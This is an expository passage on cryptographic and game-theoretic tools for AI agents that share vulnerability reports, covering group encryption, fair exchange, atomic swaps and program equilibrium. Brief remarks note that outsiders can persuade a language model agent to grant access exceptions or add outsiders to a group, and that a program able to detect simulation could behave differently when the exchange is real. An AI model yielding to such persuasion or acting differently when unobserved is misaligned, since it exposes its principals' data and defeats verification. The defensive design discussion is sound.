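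The other aim of the redesign is to withstand quantum computers. The 2003 handshake is vulnerable to them because a former member has both *H*(*id*) and *sH*(*id*), from which a quantum computer could calculate the operator's secret *s*. The former member could then work out which recorded handshakes took place between members. They could also read what those members said afterwards, unless the members had added a fresh key exchange that also resists quantum attack. Blazy and colleagues give two versions of their tag that avoid discrete logarithms, one based on hash functions and the other on lattices. The lattice version relies on the difficulty of recovering a secret from equations that contain small random errors. Because of these errors, two tags from the same member are never quite identical, so the participants check whether they are close enough.

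An agent that belongs to several groups still has to decide which membership to use before it knows anything about the other agent. Blazy and colleagues let it pick one at random and leave a better method to future work. If two agents each belong to three groups and share one, they will both pick the shared group in only one of nine attempts on average.

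## How can agents withhold information and help from non-members?

Agent A has a new flaw report that it wants to share only with members of the pool. It can check who is asking and refuse to send the report to anyone who fails the check, but then it has to be online and decide on every request. Or it can encrypt the report so that only members can read it, and post the ciphertext where anyone can download it. A then decides only once, but it can't reverse the decision because outsiders may keep the ciphertext for years.

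To help agents refuse requests, *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes credentials that are valid for a single task and give an agent only the access it needs. A language model is unreliable at enforcing such a rule, because an outsider may persuade it to make an exception. *AgentCrypt* (2025) therefore assumes that an attacker controls everything the model writes, and uses ordinary program code to enforce the policy.

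Refusing to share a report protects it only if every agent with a readable copy refuses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) notes that when several organisations deploy agents under shared rules, none of them can control the whole system. If forty members hold the report, it is only as secure as the most careless member keeps it. Agents that only pass messages along are also a risk. In an example from *AgentCrypt*, an agent requests a loan applicant's credit score through three intermediaries, all of which can read the score unless it is encrypted.

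| What outsiders want | Refusing | Encrypting |
|---|---|---|
| **Reports and other data** | works until a holder passes them on | works until a reader passes them on |
| **Use of a model** | works if the model runs on a member's server | can lock a copy that outsiders already have |
| **Computing time, payments** | works | doesn't apply |
| **A fix that the vendor gives to everyone** | doesn't work | doesn't work |

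Once a vendor ships a fix, outsiders who contributed nothing are as safe as the members. The pool can therefore offer members only a head start of the days or weeks between the report and the fix.

### When does it pay to help an admitted agent?

Suppose A shares with every agent that passes the pool's check. A share *e* of these agents are outsiders who got through and only take. The rest are members, and something such as a deposit holds them to sharing. A gets 3 from an exchange with a member and 0 from one with an outsider, so on average it gets 3(1 − *e*). If refusing everyone is worth 1, helping pays as long as

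3(1 − *e*) > 1, which means *e* < 2/3.

By this measure, a check can be wrong about more than half of those it admits and still be useful. But the limit depends on the payoffs. If A manages well alone, so that refusing is worth 2, *e* has to stay below 1/3. An outsider may also use the report to attack A. If that leaves A with −7 instead of 0, and refusing is worth what it was originally, the limit is 1/5.

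*e* is the share of outsiders among the agents that pass, and an outsider can apply many times under different names. If the pool has ten real members and receives a thousand false applications, a check that catches 98% of the false ones still lets in twenty, which brings *e* to 2/3. A stricter check lets in fewer false applicants but also turns away honest ones, who then go without the reports.

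Even a perfect membership check doesn't change what a member gains by cheating. B still gets 5 for taking and 3 for sharing, with or without a credential. If nothing holds members to sharing, A has to count members who take along with the outsiders. If all members take, A gets 0 from helping, however well the operator screens out non-members.

### A group key that changes with the membership

Members can encrypt reports for the whole pool with a single shared key. When C leaves, the operator has to send everyone else a new key, which takes 999 separate encryptions in a pool of a thousand if each member's copy is encrypted individually. Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for encrypted group chats that Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues specified in *RFC 9420*, needs only about ten.

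MLS places the members at the bottom of a tree. With eight members, A in seat 1, B in seat 2 and C in seat 3, it looks like this:

```
               1–8
           /         \
        1–4           5–8
       /   \         /   \
     1–2   3–4     5–6   7–8
     / \   / \     / \   / \
    1   2 3   4   5   6 7   8
```

Each point in the tree can have a key pair. All members see the public keys, but a member can know a private key only if the point lies on the way from its own seat to the top. C may know the private keys of 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8, and no others. If all the points have keys, A can remove C as follows:

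1. A announces the removal, and everyone discards the four keys that C knows.
2. A replaces its own key pair and picks a random secret for point 1–2. It hashes this to get a secret for 1–4, and hashes again to get one for 1–8. Each secret yields a new key pair for its point.
3. A encrypts the secret of 1–2 for seat 2, the secret of 1–4 for seat 4, and the secret of 1–8 with the public key of 5–8, which all four members on that side can open.
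4. Each member hashes upwards from the secret it received until it reaches the top. It combines the result with a secret from before the change to derive the new message keys.

C can see all three ciphertexts but can't decrypt any. A needed three encryptions for six recipients, and with 1,024 members it would need about ten. Empty seats make later changes take somewhat more work until the members around them renew their keys.

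A new member receives the current secrets in a welcome message but can't read messages the group sent before it joined. Members also renew their own keys regularly. If a thief copied B's keys last week and has only listened since, the thief can't read messages sent after B next renews them.

MLS lets any member add or remove others unless the application sets its own rule, as Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues explain in *RFC 9750*. That rule matters for a pool of AI agents because an attacker who persuades one agent to add an outsider can read everything the group sends from then on. *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, by Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026), describes a system that carries messages for agent protocols such as A2A and MCP. Documentation from AGNTCY, the project behind SLIM, shows a moderator removing a participant through MLS. The pool's operator could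 act as the moderator.

Members normally join an MLS group with a certificate that identifies them. *Attribute-Based Authentication in Secure Group Messaging for Distributed Environments* (Soler, Dafonte and colleagues, 2024) replaces the certificate with an anonymous credential. The group sets its requirements, and an applicant proves that it meets them, using a fresh key for each group so that nobody can track it across groups. With either method, an attacker who takes over the issuer can admit false members. Barnes and colleagues consider that much more serious than an attack on the server that relays the messages, which can't read them.

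The relay server can still undermine C's removal by delaying it. Until a member processes the removal, that member encrypts with the old keys, and C can read its messages.

### What a removed member can still read

C can keep every report it received before its removal. MLS requires members to delete old keys so that someone who breaks into an agent later can't decrypt earlier traffic. This protects honest members, but C can ignore the requirement or save the decrypted text. Beurdouche and colleagues note that applications often keep decrypted messages, and an intruder who finds those doesn't need any keys.

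An honest member that is offline for a long time causes a similar problem, because it still holds keys that everyone else has deleted. The recommended remedy is to evict members that stay idle too long. A company that suspends an agent for a month and keeps a snapshot of its memory should expect the group to evict that agent.

Outsiders can store ciphertexts and decrypt them later, when better computers are available. In July 2026 the IETF's *Messaging Layer Security (mls)* page still listed the versions meant to withstand quantum computers as drafts. Later decryption of a flaw report would probably do little harm, since the flaw should be fixed long before then, but customer data attached to the report may stay sensitive for decades.

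### Broadcasts to members who miss updates

MLS members have to process every change in order, so an agent that was offline must catch up before it can read anything new. Broadcast encryption, which Fiat and Naor introduced in the early 1990s, suits receivers that may never get an update, such as disc players. A version that Naor, Naor and Lotspiech published in 2001 can use the same tree with permanent keys:

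1. **Setup.** The operator picks one secret key for each point in the tree and gives each member the keys between its seat and the top. C gets the keys of 3, 3–4, 1–4 and 1–8.
2. **Broadcast.** The operator encrypts each report with a fresh key and attaches that key in encrypted form. If there are no expelled members, a single copy under the key of 1–8 is enough.
3. **Revocation.** After expelling C, the operator covers the other seats with the largest branches that don't contain seat 3. These are 1–2, 4 and 5–8, so it attaches three copies. If it also expels seat 6, it needs four, for 1–2, 4, 5 and 7–8.

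Expelled members gain nothing by combining their keys, because the operator no longer uses any of them. With a million seats and a hundred expelled members, a broadcast needs at most about 1,300 copies of the key. A refined version needs at most 199, but each member must store about 200 keys.

B can be offline for a year and still read the latest report. But B's keys never change, so a thief who steals them can open every past broadcast that B could. MLS members would have deleted most of the keys needed to open old messages. The operator can also read everything, because it made all the keys.

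### A policy inside the ciphertext

A may care more about what kind of agent a reader is than which seat it occupies. Suppose only members who are also auditors should see certain details in a report. The layered encryption of hidden credentials works here only if the layers name a particular reader. Otherwise, a member who isn't an auditor and an auditor who isn't a member could each remove one layer and read the details together.

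Attribute-based encryption, which grew out of work by Sahai and Waters in 2005, prevents this. The policy "member AND auditor" becomes part of the ciphertext. A simplified version works with the toy pairing used for secret handshakes, in which pairing *aP* with *bP* gives 2^(*ab*) modulo 23 and multiples of *P* count modulo 11:

1. **Setup.** The operator picks three secrets: 5 for the whole system, 2 for "member" and 3 for "auditor". It publishes 2*P*, 3*P* and 2⁵, which leaves 9.
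2. **Keys.** B is both a member and an auditor. The operator picks a random number for B, say 4, and keeps it secret. B's general key is (5 + 4)*P* = 9*P*. Its member key is (4/2)*P* = 2*P*, and its auditor key is (4/3)*P*, which is 5*P* because 3 · 5 leaves 4.
3. **Encryption.** A picks the random number 7 and encrypts the report with a key derived from 9⁷, which leaves 4. It splits 7 into 5 for "member" and 2 for "auditor", and publishes 7*P*, 5 · 2*P* = 10*P* and 2 · 3*P* = 6*P* with the ciphertext.
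4. **Decryption.** B pairs its member key with 10*P* and gets 6, pairs its auditor key with 6*P* and gets 3, and multiplies the results to get 18. It then pairs its general key with 7*P* and gets 3. Dividing 3 by 18 gives 4, because 18 · 4 leaves 3.

The general key gives B the value it wants multiplied by 2^(4 · 7), where 4 is B's own random number. The other two keys give 2^(4 · 5) and 2^(4 · 2). Their product is 2^(4 · 7), so B can divide that factor out.

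Suppose E is only a member, with the random number 8, and F is only an auditor, with the random number 10. E can compute 2^(8 · 5) and F can compute 2^(10 · 2). E's general key requires 2^(8 · 7) and F's requires 2^(10 · 7), but the product of their two values is neither. If they use it anyway, they get 6 or 2 instead of 4. Attributes combine only if the operator issued them with the same random number, and it uses a new one for each agent. For the policy "member OR auditor", A would put the full 7 into both parts, so either attribute would be enough.

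Removing a member is harder here, because an attribute key works for as long as senders use that attribute. As with the secret points in the handshake, the operator can put a date in the attribute, such as "member in October 2026", and issue new keys every month. *Secure Multi-LLM Agentic AI and Agentification for Edge General Intelligence by Zero-Trust* (2025) describes a scheme by Xiao and colleagues that supports revocation and hides the policy, from which outsiders might otherwise learn what kind of reader a report is for. The scheme can protect datasets, prompts and answers that language models exchange.

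*SECNEURON* (2025) applies attribute-based encryption to a model that runs on the user's own machine. It encrypts the model's neurons so that a user can unlock only those needed for permitted tasks. The paper proves that users can't combine their keys to unlock a task that none of them may perform. But the encryption doesn't stop users with different permissions from each performing a permitted task and sharing the results.

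### When a member passes the report on

All these schemes stop protecting a report once an authorised reader has decrypted it, which is the most serious objection to them. B can forward the text, hand over its keys, or answer an outsider's questions about the flaw. Chapman (2026), in *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging*, proposes running MLS between agents that use A2A and attaching a signed purpose, and optionally an expiry time, to each message. The receiver's software must enforce the purpose, and Chapman concedes that a receiver that doesn't can use the decrypted message for anything. The signature lets the pool prove which limit A set, but not whether B respected it.

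If a member leaks keys, the operator may be able to find out which member it was. Chor, Fiat and Naor introduced traitor tracing for this purpose in 1994. Suppose somebody sells a program that decrypts the pool's broadcasts, and the operator buys a copy. In the simplest design, each member has its own key, and each broadcast contains one encrypted copy of the report's key per member. The operator feeds the program a series of test broadcasts:

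1. In the first test all eight copies are genuine, and the program works.
2. The operator replaces the copy for seat 1 with random data, then also the copy for seat 2, and so on. With no genuine copy left, the program has to fail.
3. The operator notes the seat at which the program stopped working. Without that seat's key, the program couldn't have noticed the last change, so it must contain the key.

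If the program contains the keys of seats 3 and 6, it may keep working until the operator spoils the copy for seat 6. If it instead compares its two copies and shuts down when they differ, it stops when the operator spoils the copy for seat 3. Either way, the operator finds one of the leaked keys and can then revoke it and repeat the test to find the other. Later schemes do this with much shorter broadcasts.

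Tracing doesn't work with an MLS group key, because all members can compute the same message keys and a leaked one could have come from any of them. If the operator issued the keys, even a successful trace may not convince an arbitrator, since the operator could have built the traced program itself. Tracing also doesn't help against a member who forwards only the decrypted report.

The operator can watermark the report by giving each member a slightly different version, so that the wording of a public copy shows whose it was. Six places with two possible wordings each make 64 versions, enough for forty members. But two members can compare their copies, find the differences, and mix the versions. A language model can also destroy the marks by paraphrasing the report. An attacker needs only the name of the vulnerable function, which is the same in every copy. Even if a mark survives, it doesn't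 show whether the member leaked the report deliberately or someone broke into its systems.

Expulsion cuts the culprit off from future reports but can't recover the one that leaked. It is mainly useful as a threat, which weakens when leaks are hard to trace. Suppose a cheating member gets 5 per exchange until the pool identifies it, which happens with probability *d* each time, and 1 per exchange after its expulsion. Sharing is then at least as good as cheating if the chance of another exchange is always at least 1/(1 + *d*). If the pool catches every cheat, this minimum is 50%, the same as for a pair of agents who can see each other's moves. If it catches one in four, the minimum is 80%. The result also depends on expulsion lasting, so the operator has to recognise the company behind an agent when it reapplies under a new name.

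## Can agents exchange promises when neither wants to go first?

Agents A and B want to investigate a browser flaw together. Their draft contract bars each from working on the flaw with anyone else for a month, and each will sign only if the other does. If A signs first, it must turn away other partners while B is still free. B can spend a week looking for a better partner and sign only if it finds none. B can also show A's signature to a third agent to get a better offer.

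A could add a condition that the contract takes effect only when both have signed. A is then bound only if B is, but B still decides alone whether there will be a contract. A deadline for B's answer shortens this option without removing it. *Fair and optimistic quantum contract signing* (2011) notes that such an option is useful on the stock market. Suppose A signs an offer to buy B's shares at 100. B can sign and get 100 if the price falls to 90, or sell to someone else if it rises to 110.

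### Sealed choices

Agents that only need to choose without seeing each other's choices can use commit-and-reveal. Each agent posts a hash commitment to its choice, then opens it once all the commitments are in.

Suppose the pool auctions a night on a shared test machine. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bids 60 and B bids 40, so A should pay 40. But an auctioneer who can read the bids can add a fake one of 59, so that A pays 59. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues mention this trick in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023) and note that signatures and commitment schemes can help against dishonest auctioneers. If all bidders post sealed bids by noon and open them afterwards, the auctioneer has to choose any fake bid before it knows the real ones.

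Each bidder should include its name in the hash. Otherwise B could post a copy of A's commitment, wait for A to open it, and repeat the opening as its own. With Pedersen commitments, B could outbid A without knowing A's bid. If A posts *C* = 60*G* + *rH*, B can post *C* + *G*, which is a commitment to 61 with the same *r*. Once A reveals 60 and *r*, B can open its own commitment with 61 and *r*. To prevent this, when posting a commitment, bidders have to prove that they know the number inside.

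The main weakness of commit-and-reveal is that an agent may refuse to open its commitment. The auctioneer could post sealed bids of 45, 50, 55 and 59 under false names, wait until A has revealed 60, and open only the 59. A deposit that bidders lose if they don't open their bids makes this more expensive.

Sealing doesn't solve the contract problem either. A and B could seal their signatures, but whoever is due to open second can read the other's signature and never open their own.

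### Why the last message favours someone

Even and Yacobi showed around 1980 that this difficulty is hard to avoid. Even, Goldreich and Lempel (1985), in *A Randomized Protocol for Signing Contracts*, restate the result with two requirements. If both agents follow the protocol, each ends up with the other's signature. If only one follows it, the other can't get that agent's signature without giving its own. No two-party protocol can meet both if a single message lets an agent that didn't know even one bit of the other's signature compute all of it. Later authors often state the result more broadly. According to *Assume-Guarantee Synthesis for Digital Contract Signing* (2010), no deterministic protocol for signing contracts works without an arbiter that everyone trusts.

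Suppose A can compute B's signature after message 4, and B can compute A's after message 5. A can then stop before sending message 5, leaving B without A's signature. The agents can't get each other's signatures at the same moment, because each message reaches only one of them. Agreeing to send at the same time doesn't help, since either agent can wait for the other's message before sending its own.

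Randomised protocols can avoid the sudden jump, but Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved a limit that applies to them too. Two agents want to agree on a random bit, and each must settle on a bit even if the other goes silent. If honest agents always agree after *r* rounds, with a message each way per round, then one of them can cheat and shift the odds of the other's bit by at least

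1 / (8*r* + 2).

With 101 rounds, that is about 0.12 percentage points. Reducing it to one in a million would take at least 125,000 rounds. Stronger cryptography doesn't help, because a cheating agent only has to follow the protocol and stop at the right moment.

The proof uses the bit each agent would choose if the other stopped at a given point. Before the first message, the two agents' bits are independent, so they match only about half the time. At the end they always match, so some message in between must make a match more likely. The sender of that message can check its own bit before sending. If the bit is the one it wants, it sends the message and then stops. Otherwise, it stops without sending. Cleve averages over all such strategies and shows that at least one achieves the bias.

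The limit also rules out a perfectly fair exchange of secrets between two agents. If A and B could exchange random bits so that either both learned the other's bit or neither did, they could add the two bits to get a perfect coin toss. If the exchange failed, an honest agent would use its own bit, and a cheating agent would have learned nothing to help it decide when to stop.

The bias can still be small enough to tolerate. In Blum's coin toss, A can refuse to open its seal when it has lost. If B then tosses its own coin, A wins 75% of the time. Cleve describes a protocol that repeats the toss many times and takes the majority result. If A refuses to open one seal, B continues alone with random bits. With 101 tosses, A can raise its chance of winning to at most about 54%. Researchers later found two-party protocols whose bias shrinks as fast as Cleve's limit allows.

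Larger groups can toss a nearly perfect coin if fewer than half of the participants cheat. Beimel, Omri and Orlov recall in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority* that if half or more may cheat, the bias is again at least proportional to 1/*r*. Each agent counts as a participant, so a company that runs three of five agents controls a majority.

### Releasing a signature bit by bit

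Even, Goldreich and Lempel get round the problem by having both agents release their secrets gradually. Each agent makes, say, 100 pairs of secret keys. It signs a statement that the contract binds it once the other agent can show both keys of any pair. The exchange has two stages:

1. Each agent sends its pairs by *oblivious transfer*, a method that gives the receiver one key of each pair without telling the sender which one.
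2. The agents take turns revealing the first bit of all 200 keys, then the second bit, and so on.

To cheat in the second stage, B has to send false bits for one key in every pair. A already knows one key of each pair and will notice if B falsifies that one. B therefore has to guess correctly which key A doesn't know in all 100 pairs.

If B stops early, it is only one bit ahead, so A needs about twice as long as B to find a missing key by trial and error. This is fair only if both have similar computing power, which Even and colleagues assume explicitly. Suppose B stops when it lacks 59 bits of each key and A lacks 60. At a billion guesses a second, A may need 37 years. If B's principal has a million times as much computing power, B needs less than ten minutes.

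*A fair protocol for signing contracts* drops this assumption but adds a judge, whom honest agents never need. It calls a protocol fair if, whenever one agent gets the other's signature, the other almost certainly gets one too. To achieve this, A and B take turns signing the contract "at 1%", then at slightly higher values. In a dispute, the judge computes a number between 0 and 100 from the contract's text and a secret of its own. Suppose B holds A's signature at 51% and A holds B's at 50%. If the number is 50 or less, the contract binds both, and if it is above 51, it binds neither. Only a number between 50 and 51 leaves A bound alone. The judge doesn't need to keep records, because the same text always gives the same number.

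### An arbiter for disputes only

The simplest fair exchange uses a third party that collects both signatures and forwards them only when it has both. The same method works for two anonymous agents that want to reveal their identities at the same moment. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner hold that the agents can't do this fairly without a third party. But a third party that handles every exchange can become a bottleneck.

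In *optimistic fair exchange*, the third party is an arbiter that acts only if something goes wrong. Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (1998), showed how to do this with ordinary signatures, including Schnorr's. In the earlier small-number example, B's signature was (16, 3), and a verifier checked that 2³ equals 16 · 13³, which leaves 8 modulo 23. B can reveal the 16 and the 8 but hold back the 3. At realistic sizes, A can't find the missing number, because that would require solving a discrete logarithm. The exchange then works like this:

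1. B encrypts the 3 with the arbiter's public key and sends A the ciphertext, with a zero-knowledge proof that it contains the missing number. A label on the ciphertext states what A must give in return.
2. A checks the proof and sends B its own signature.
3. B sends A the 3, which completes B's signature.

If B skips the last step, A takes the ciphertext and its own signature to the arbiter. The arbiter checks A's signature, forwards it to B, and decrypts the 3 for A.

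B may also be left waiting after the first step. Earlier protocols set a time limit, but a long one left an agent waiting and a short one exposed the other to cheating. Asokan and colleagues instead let an agent ask the arbiter to cancel the exchange. If B cancels before A asks for B's signature to be decrypted, the arbiter will refuse to decrypt anything for A. If A asked first, B receives A's signature. Both agents therefore get a signature or neither does, as long as the arbiter is honest and they can eventually reach it. A dishonest arbiter could decrypt B's signature for A and give B nothing.

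Optimistic exchange still lets one agent choose whether to complete or cancel the deal while the other waits. *Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) proves that this advantage exists in every protocol that is fair, avoids the arbiter when all goes well, and lets both sides end the wait. In its example, a broker offers shares to a buyer. The buyer signs, sets the money aside, and waits for the broker's final message, because going to the arbiter takes time or money. Meanwhile the broker looks for someone who will sell the shares for less. If it finds nobody, it cancels by falsely telling the arbiter that the buyer never answered.

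A protocol can at least be *abuse-free*, meaning the broker can't prove to anyone else that it has this power. The broker then can't get a better offer by showing a third agent the buyer's commitment, as B could with A's signature on the exclusive contract.

### Signatures that take effect together

Chen, Kudla and Paterson, in *Concurrent Signatures* (2004), do without an arbiter. Both agents sign, but outsiders can't tell who made either signature until one of the agents releases a secret called the *keystone*. The method resembles a ring signature with two keys, in which the signer invents the other agent's half and the two challenges have to add up to a hash:

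1. A picks a keystone, whose hash is, say, 2. It invents B's half of the signature with 2 as the challenge. If the hash for the whole signature is 10, A has to answer the challenge 8 with its own private key.
2. B signs its promise in the same way, with the same 2 as the challenge for A's half.
3. A releases the keystone, and both signatures become binding.

Before the last step, B could have made A's signature by inventing A's half and answering its own challenge. But B would then have had no control over that challenge, and at realistic sizes couldn't have made it equal the hash of a known keystone. The keystone therefore shows that A made the first signature and B the second.

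Chen and colleagues say their scheme falls just short of fair exchange. A alone decides whether to release the keystone, so it can look for a better partner first. It could also show the keystone privately to an arbitrator and leave B unaware that the contract is in force.

A shared ledger can prevent that last trick. A and B each sign an ordinary promise that takes effect if the secret behind a certain hash appears on the ledger before noon. A still decides whether to publish the secret, but if A does, both promises take effect at once and both agents can see that they have.

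### Swaps with deadlines

Smart contracts can carry out the exchange if the things being exchanged are on ledgers. *A Formal Treatment of Contract Signature* (2020) describes such uses of blockchains as a way to decentralise the trusted third party. The best-known method is the *atomic swap*. According to *Enhancing Blockchain Cross Chain Interoperability* (2025), TierNolan proposed it on a Bitcoin forum in 2013, and it remained largely theoretical for four years.

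Suppose A has 100 tokens on one ledger and wants B's computing credits, which are on another. Each agent locks its asset in a smart contract with a *hash lock* and a *time lock*. The contract hands the asset to the other agent if that agent presents the secret behind a hash before a deadline, and otherwise returns it. Assume that an hour is always enough for one agent to change a contract and for the other to notice. They start at 9:00:

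1. A picks a secret *s* and computes *h* = hash(*s*). By 10:00 it locks its tokens. B can claim them with *s* until 13:00.
2. B checks A's contract. By 11:00 it locks its credits under the same *h*. A can claim them with *s* until 12:00.
3. A claims the credits before 12:00. To do so, it has to publish *s* on B's ledger.
4. B copies *s* and claims the tokens before 13:00.

B needs the extra hour because it learns *s* only when A uses it. This is what happens if something goes wrong:

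| What happens | A ends up with | B ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| **B never locks its credits** | its tokens, after a wait | its credits |
| **A never uses *s*** | its tokens, after a wait | its credits, after a wait |
| **Both deadlines are 13:00, and A claims at 12:59** | tokens and credits | nothing |
| **The deadlines are the wrong way round** | tokens and credits | nothing |
| **B is offline until after 13:00** | tokens and credits | nothing |

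If both deadlines are at 13:00, B has only a minute to react. If the deadlines are reversed, A can take its tokens back at 12:00 and then use *s* to claim the credits before 13:00, and B can't prevent this however fast it reacts. B can avoid both problems by checking A's deadline before it locks anything. It must also let A lock first, because A knows *s* and could otherwise take B's credits immediately.

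An agent that goes offline can lose everything even if the other agent is honest. Engel, Herlihy and Xue (2021), in *Failure is (literally) an Option*, contrast this with older protocols for keeping copies of a database consistent, where a machine that crashes can get the outcome from the others when it comes back.

Longer chains work the same way. In Herlihy (2018), *Atomic Cross-Chain Swaps*, Alice pays Bob in one currency, Bob pays Carol in another, and Carol transfers a car to Alice. If each step takes at most an hour, the deadlines for claiming these transfers are six, five and four hours after the start, respectively. Alice claims the car first, then Carol claims Bob's payment, and Bob claims Alice's. If Carol forgets to claim, only she loses. Herlihy also proved that such a swap can give everyone a reason to take part only if a chain of transfers leads from each party to every other.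 Otherwise, some parties could do better by withholding their assets from others who give them nothing in return.

The two-party swap also gives each agent an option to back out. Once A locks its tokens, B can watch the market and walk away if prices change, while A's tokens stay locked until 13:00. After B locks its credits, A can do the same to B. Engel and colleagues therefore require an agent that walks away to pay a premium, often about 2% of the value.

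Suppose each agent should get 2 tokens if the other abandons the swap. Before they lock their assets, A deposits a premium of 4 tokens and B deposits a premium of 2. If A later refuses to use *s*, B receives A's 4. But without *s*, B can't claim A's assets, so B's contract treats B as having failed too and sends B's 2 to A. B gains 2 overall, as intended. One agent still has to deposit its premium first, but that agent risks having only a few tokens locked for a while, rather than 100.

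An ordinary swap is also easy to spot, because the same hash appears on both ledgers. *Adaptor signatures* avoid this by letting B calculate the secret from the signature A publishes to claim B's credits, so no common hash appears on the ledgers.

B can also use a hash lock to sell A a flaw report. B encrypts the report and sends A the ciphertext along with the hash of the key. A locks a payment that B can claim only by publishing the key. But A can't tell whether the ciphertext contains a real report before paying. Asokan and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion that an independent authority certify the quality of such data.

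### What changes with software agents

In 1985, Even and colleagues expected that pairs of computers would sign contracts. But AI agents can negotiate with many partners at once, and some security proofs cover only a single pair. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange in a Multi-user Setting*, Dodis, Lee and Yum showed that a scheme proven secure for one user could be broken when there were several. Ordinary signatures and public-key encryption don't have this problem, so a designer could easily overlook it. An agent that runs hundreds of exchanges through one arbiter needs a scheme proven secure for many users.

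Speed makes options more valuable. The longer the buyer waits, the more likely the broker is to find a better deal, and an agent that can ask hundreds of sellers in a minute can search widely even during a short wait. Faster agents can't shorten the deadlines in a swap much, because these depend on how quickly the ledgers record changes.

Fast programs already exploit the order of transactions on ledgers. Sun and colleagues describe how those who decide the order can simulate other agents' pending moves and insert their own just before or after them. They also expect agents to flood a network to stop a mediator from seeing their rivals' commitments. In the swap above, an attacker who kept B's claim off the ledger from 12:00 to 13:00 would do as much damage as a power cut.

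Restarts create a similar risk. If B's operator restores B from a snapshot made at 10:00, B won't remember that it has to claim the tokens by 13:00. Database protocols deal with crashes by writing each decision to permanent storage before announcing it. An agent could do the same with its secrets and deadlines, and leave the claim to an ordinary program that watches the ledger.

An agent that has walked away from fifty swaps can also return under a new name, and Sun and colleagues think identity checks are an impractical way to prevent this. A premium paid in advance still works against an agent with no history, because the other side can collect it without knowing who paid it.

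## Can an agent prove how it will behave?

Before sending B a report, A would ideally read the program that decides what B does with it. *Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies this ideal case, in which players submit programs that can read each other before they act.

Suppose A and B meet only once, and each submits this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, share. Otherwise, only take." Both share and get 3. If B submits anything else, A's program takes and B gets at most 1. Neither agent gains by switching to another program, which makes the pair a *program equilibrium*. The agents need no deposit, court or later exchange to enforce sharing.

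Exact matching makes this cooperation brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding even a comment ends it. Two companies that write the same policy independently will almost never produce the same text.

Tennenholtz also proved a more general result, known as a folk theorem. As *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* summarises it, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each side at least what it could guarantee itself, even if they meet only once. Reading each other's code therefore makes cooperation possible but doesn't determine its terms. In the pool, an agent can guarantee itself 1 by taking, so the theorem allows 3 each, but it also allows an outcome in which B always shares and A takes half the time, which gives A 4 and B 1.5 on average.

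### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program checks what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) analyses a cautious program that searches for a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will share with it. It shares if it finds one and takes otherwise. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

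Two cautious programs seem to be stuck, because each waits for proof that the other will share. Critch and colleagues put the case to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% predicted that both searches would fail. In fact both programs share if the length limit is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. If a proof system can show that "a proof of *P* would make *P* true", then it can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "both programs share":

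1. Suppose a short enough proof of *P* exists. Both programs will find it.
2. A program that finds it shares, so both share and *P* is true.
3. The proof system can confirm the first two steps from the code alone. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove *P*.
4. Both programs find this proof and share.

The original theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, so Critch and colleagues use a version for searches that have to stop.

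The same reasoning works against a trusting program, which shares unless it finds proof that the other program will take. If *P* is "both programs take", a proof of *P* would again make *P* true, so two trusting programs find the proof and take. They would share if they could not read each other's code.

Critch and colleagues could only conjecture what happens when a cautious program meets a trusting one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) settled the question for a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically. Swapping "share" and "take" throughout turns the cautious program into the trusting one, and turns every proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. Since no opponent can exploit the cautious program, it takes and gets 5, while the trusting one shares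 and gets 0. The researchers verified the result in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

A cautious program rewards only cooperation that it can verify. If B's code is too tangled to analyse, A takes even if B would have shared. A short limit on proof length can also prevent verification. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a program that searches only proofs of up to 10 characters can't show that a program written to always take will do so. With a limit of a billion characters it can, but trying every possible text in alphabetical order would take far too long. Critch and colleagues suggest that real programs start with the most promising proofs.

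### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs simulate each other instead of using proofs. With a small probability, say 1%, his program shares without simulating the other program. Otherwise it does whatever the other program would do against it. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another, but each level has a 1% chance of ending the chain, so the chain has 100 levels on average. The last copy shares, and so does every copy above it. A program that always takes gets 5 from this one in 1% of cases and 1 in the rest. That averages 1.04, much less than the 3 it would get by sharing.

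The simulated program must not be able to detect the simulation, or it could share in the simulation but take when the exchange is real. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that simulating programs can't reach all of the folk theorem's outcomes unless they have access to the same random numbers.

Language models offer a looser way to read code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs for such games, including code that analysed the opponent's program and adapted to it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* uses a language model as an approximate interpreter of the other agent's code. A language model can ignore comments and differences in style, but it gives A only a judgment about B's program, and B could write code that misleads it.

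### Secrets that only a bound agent receives

Agents may also fail to cooperate because each knows something the other doesn't. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that dispute a territory. The first country thinks the second's army is probably weak, so it proposes a split that gives the second little of the territory. But the army is strong, and the second country prefers war to the offer.

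The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is the army's weak point. Suppose the first country gains 2 from a surprise attack that hits the weak point and loses 3 from one that misses. If it has to guess, it loses 0.5 on average, so it won't launch a surprise attack. After an inspection, it would know where to attack and would gain 2. The second country therefore refuses the inspectors, and the war goes ahead.

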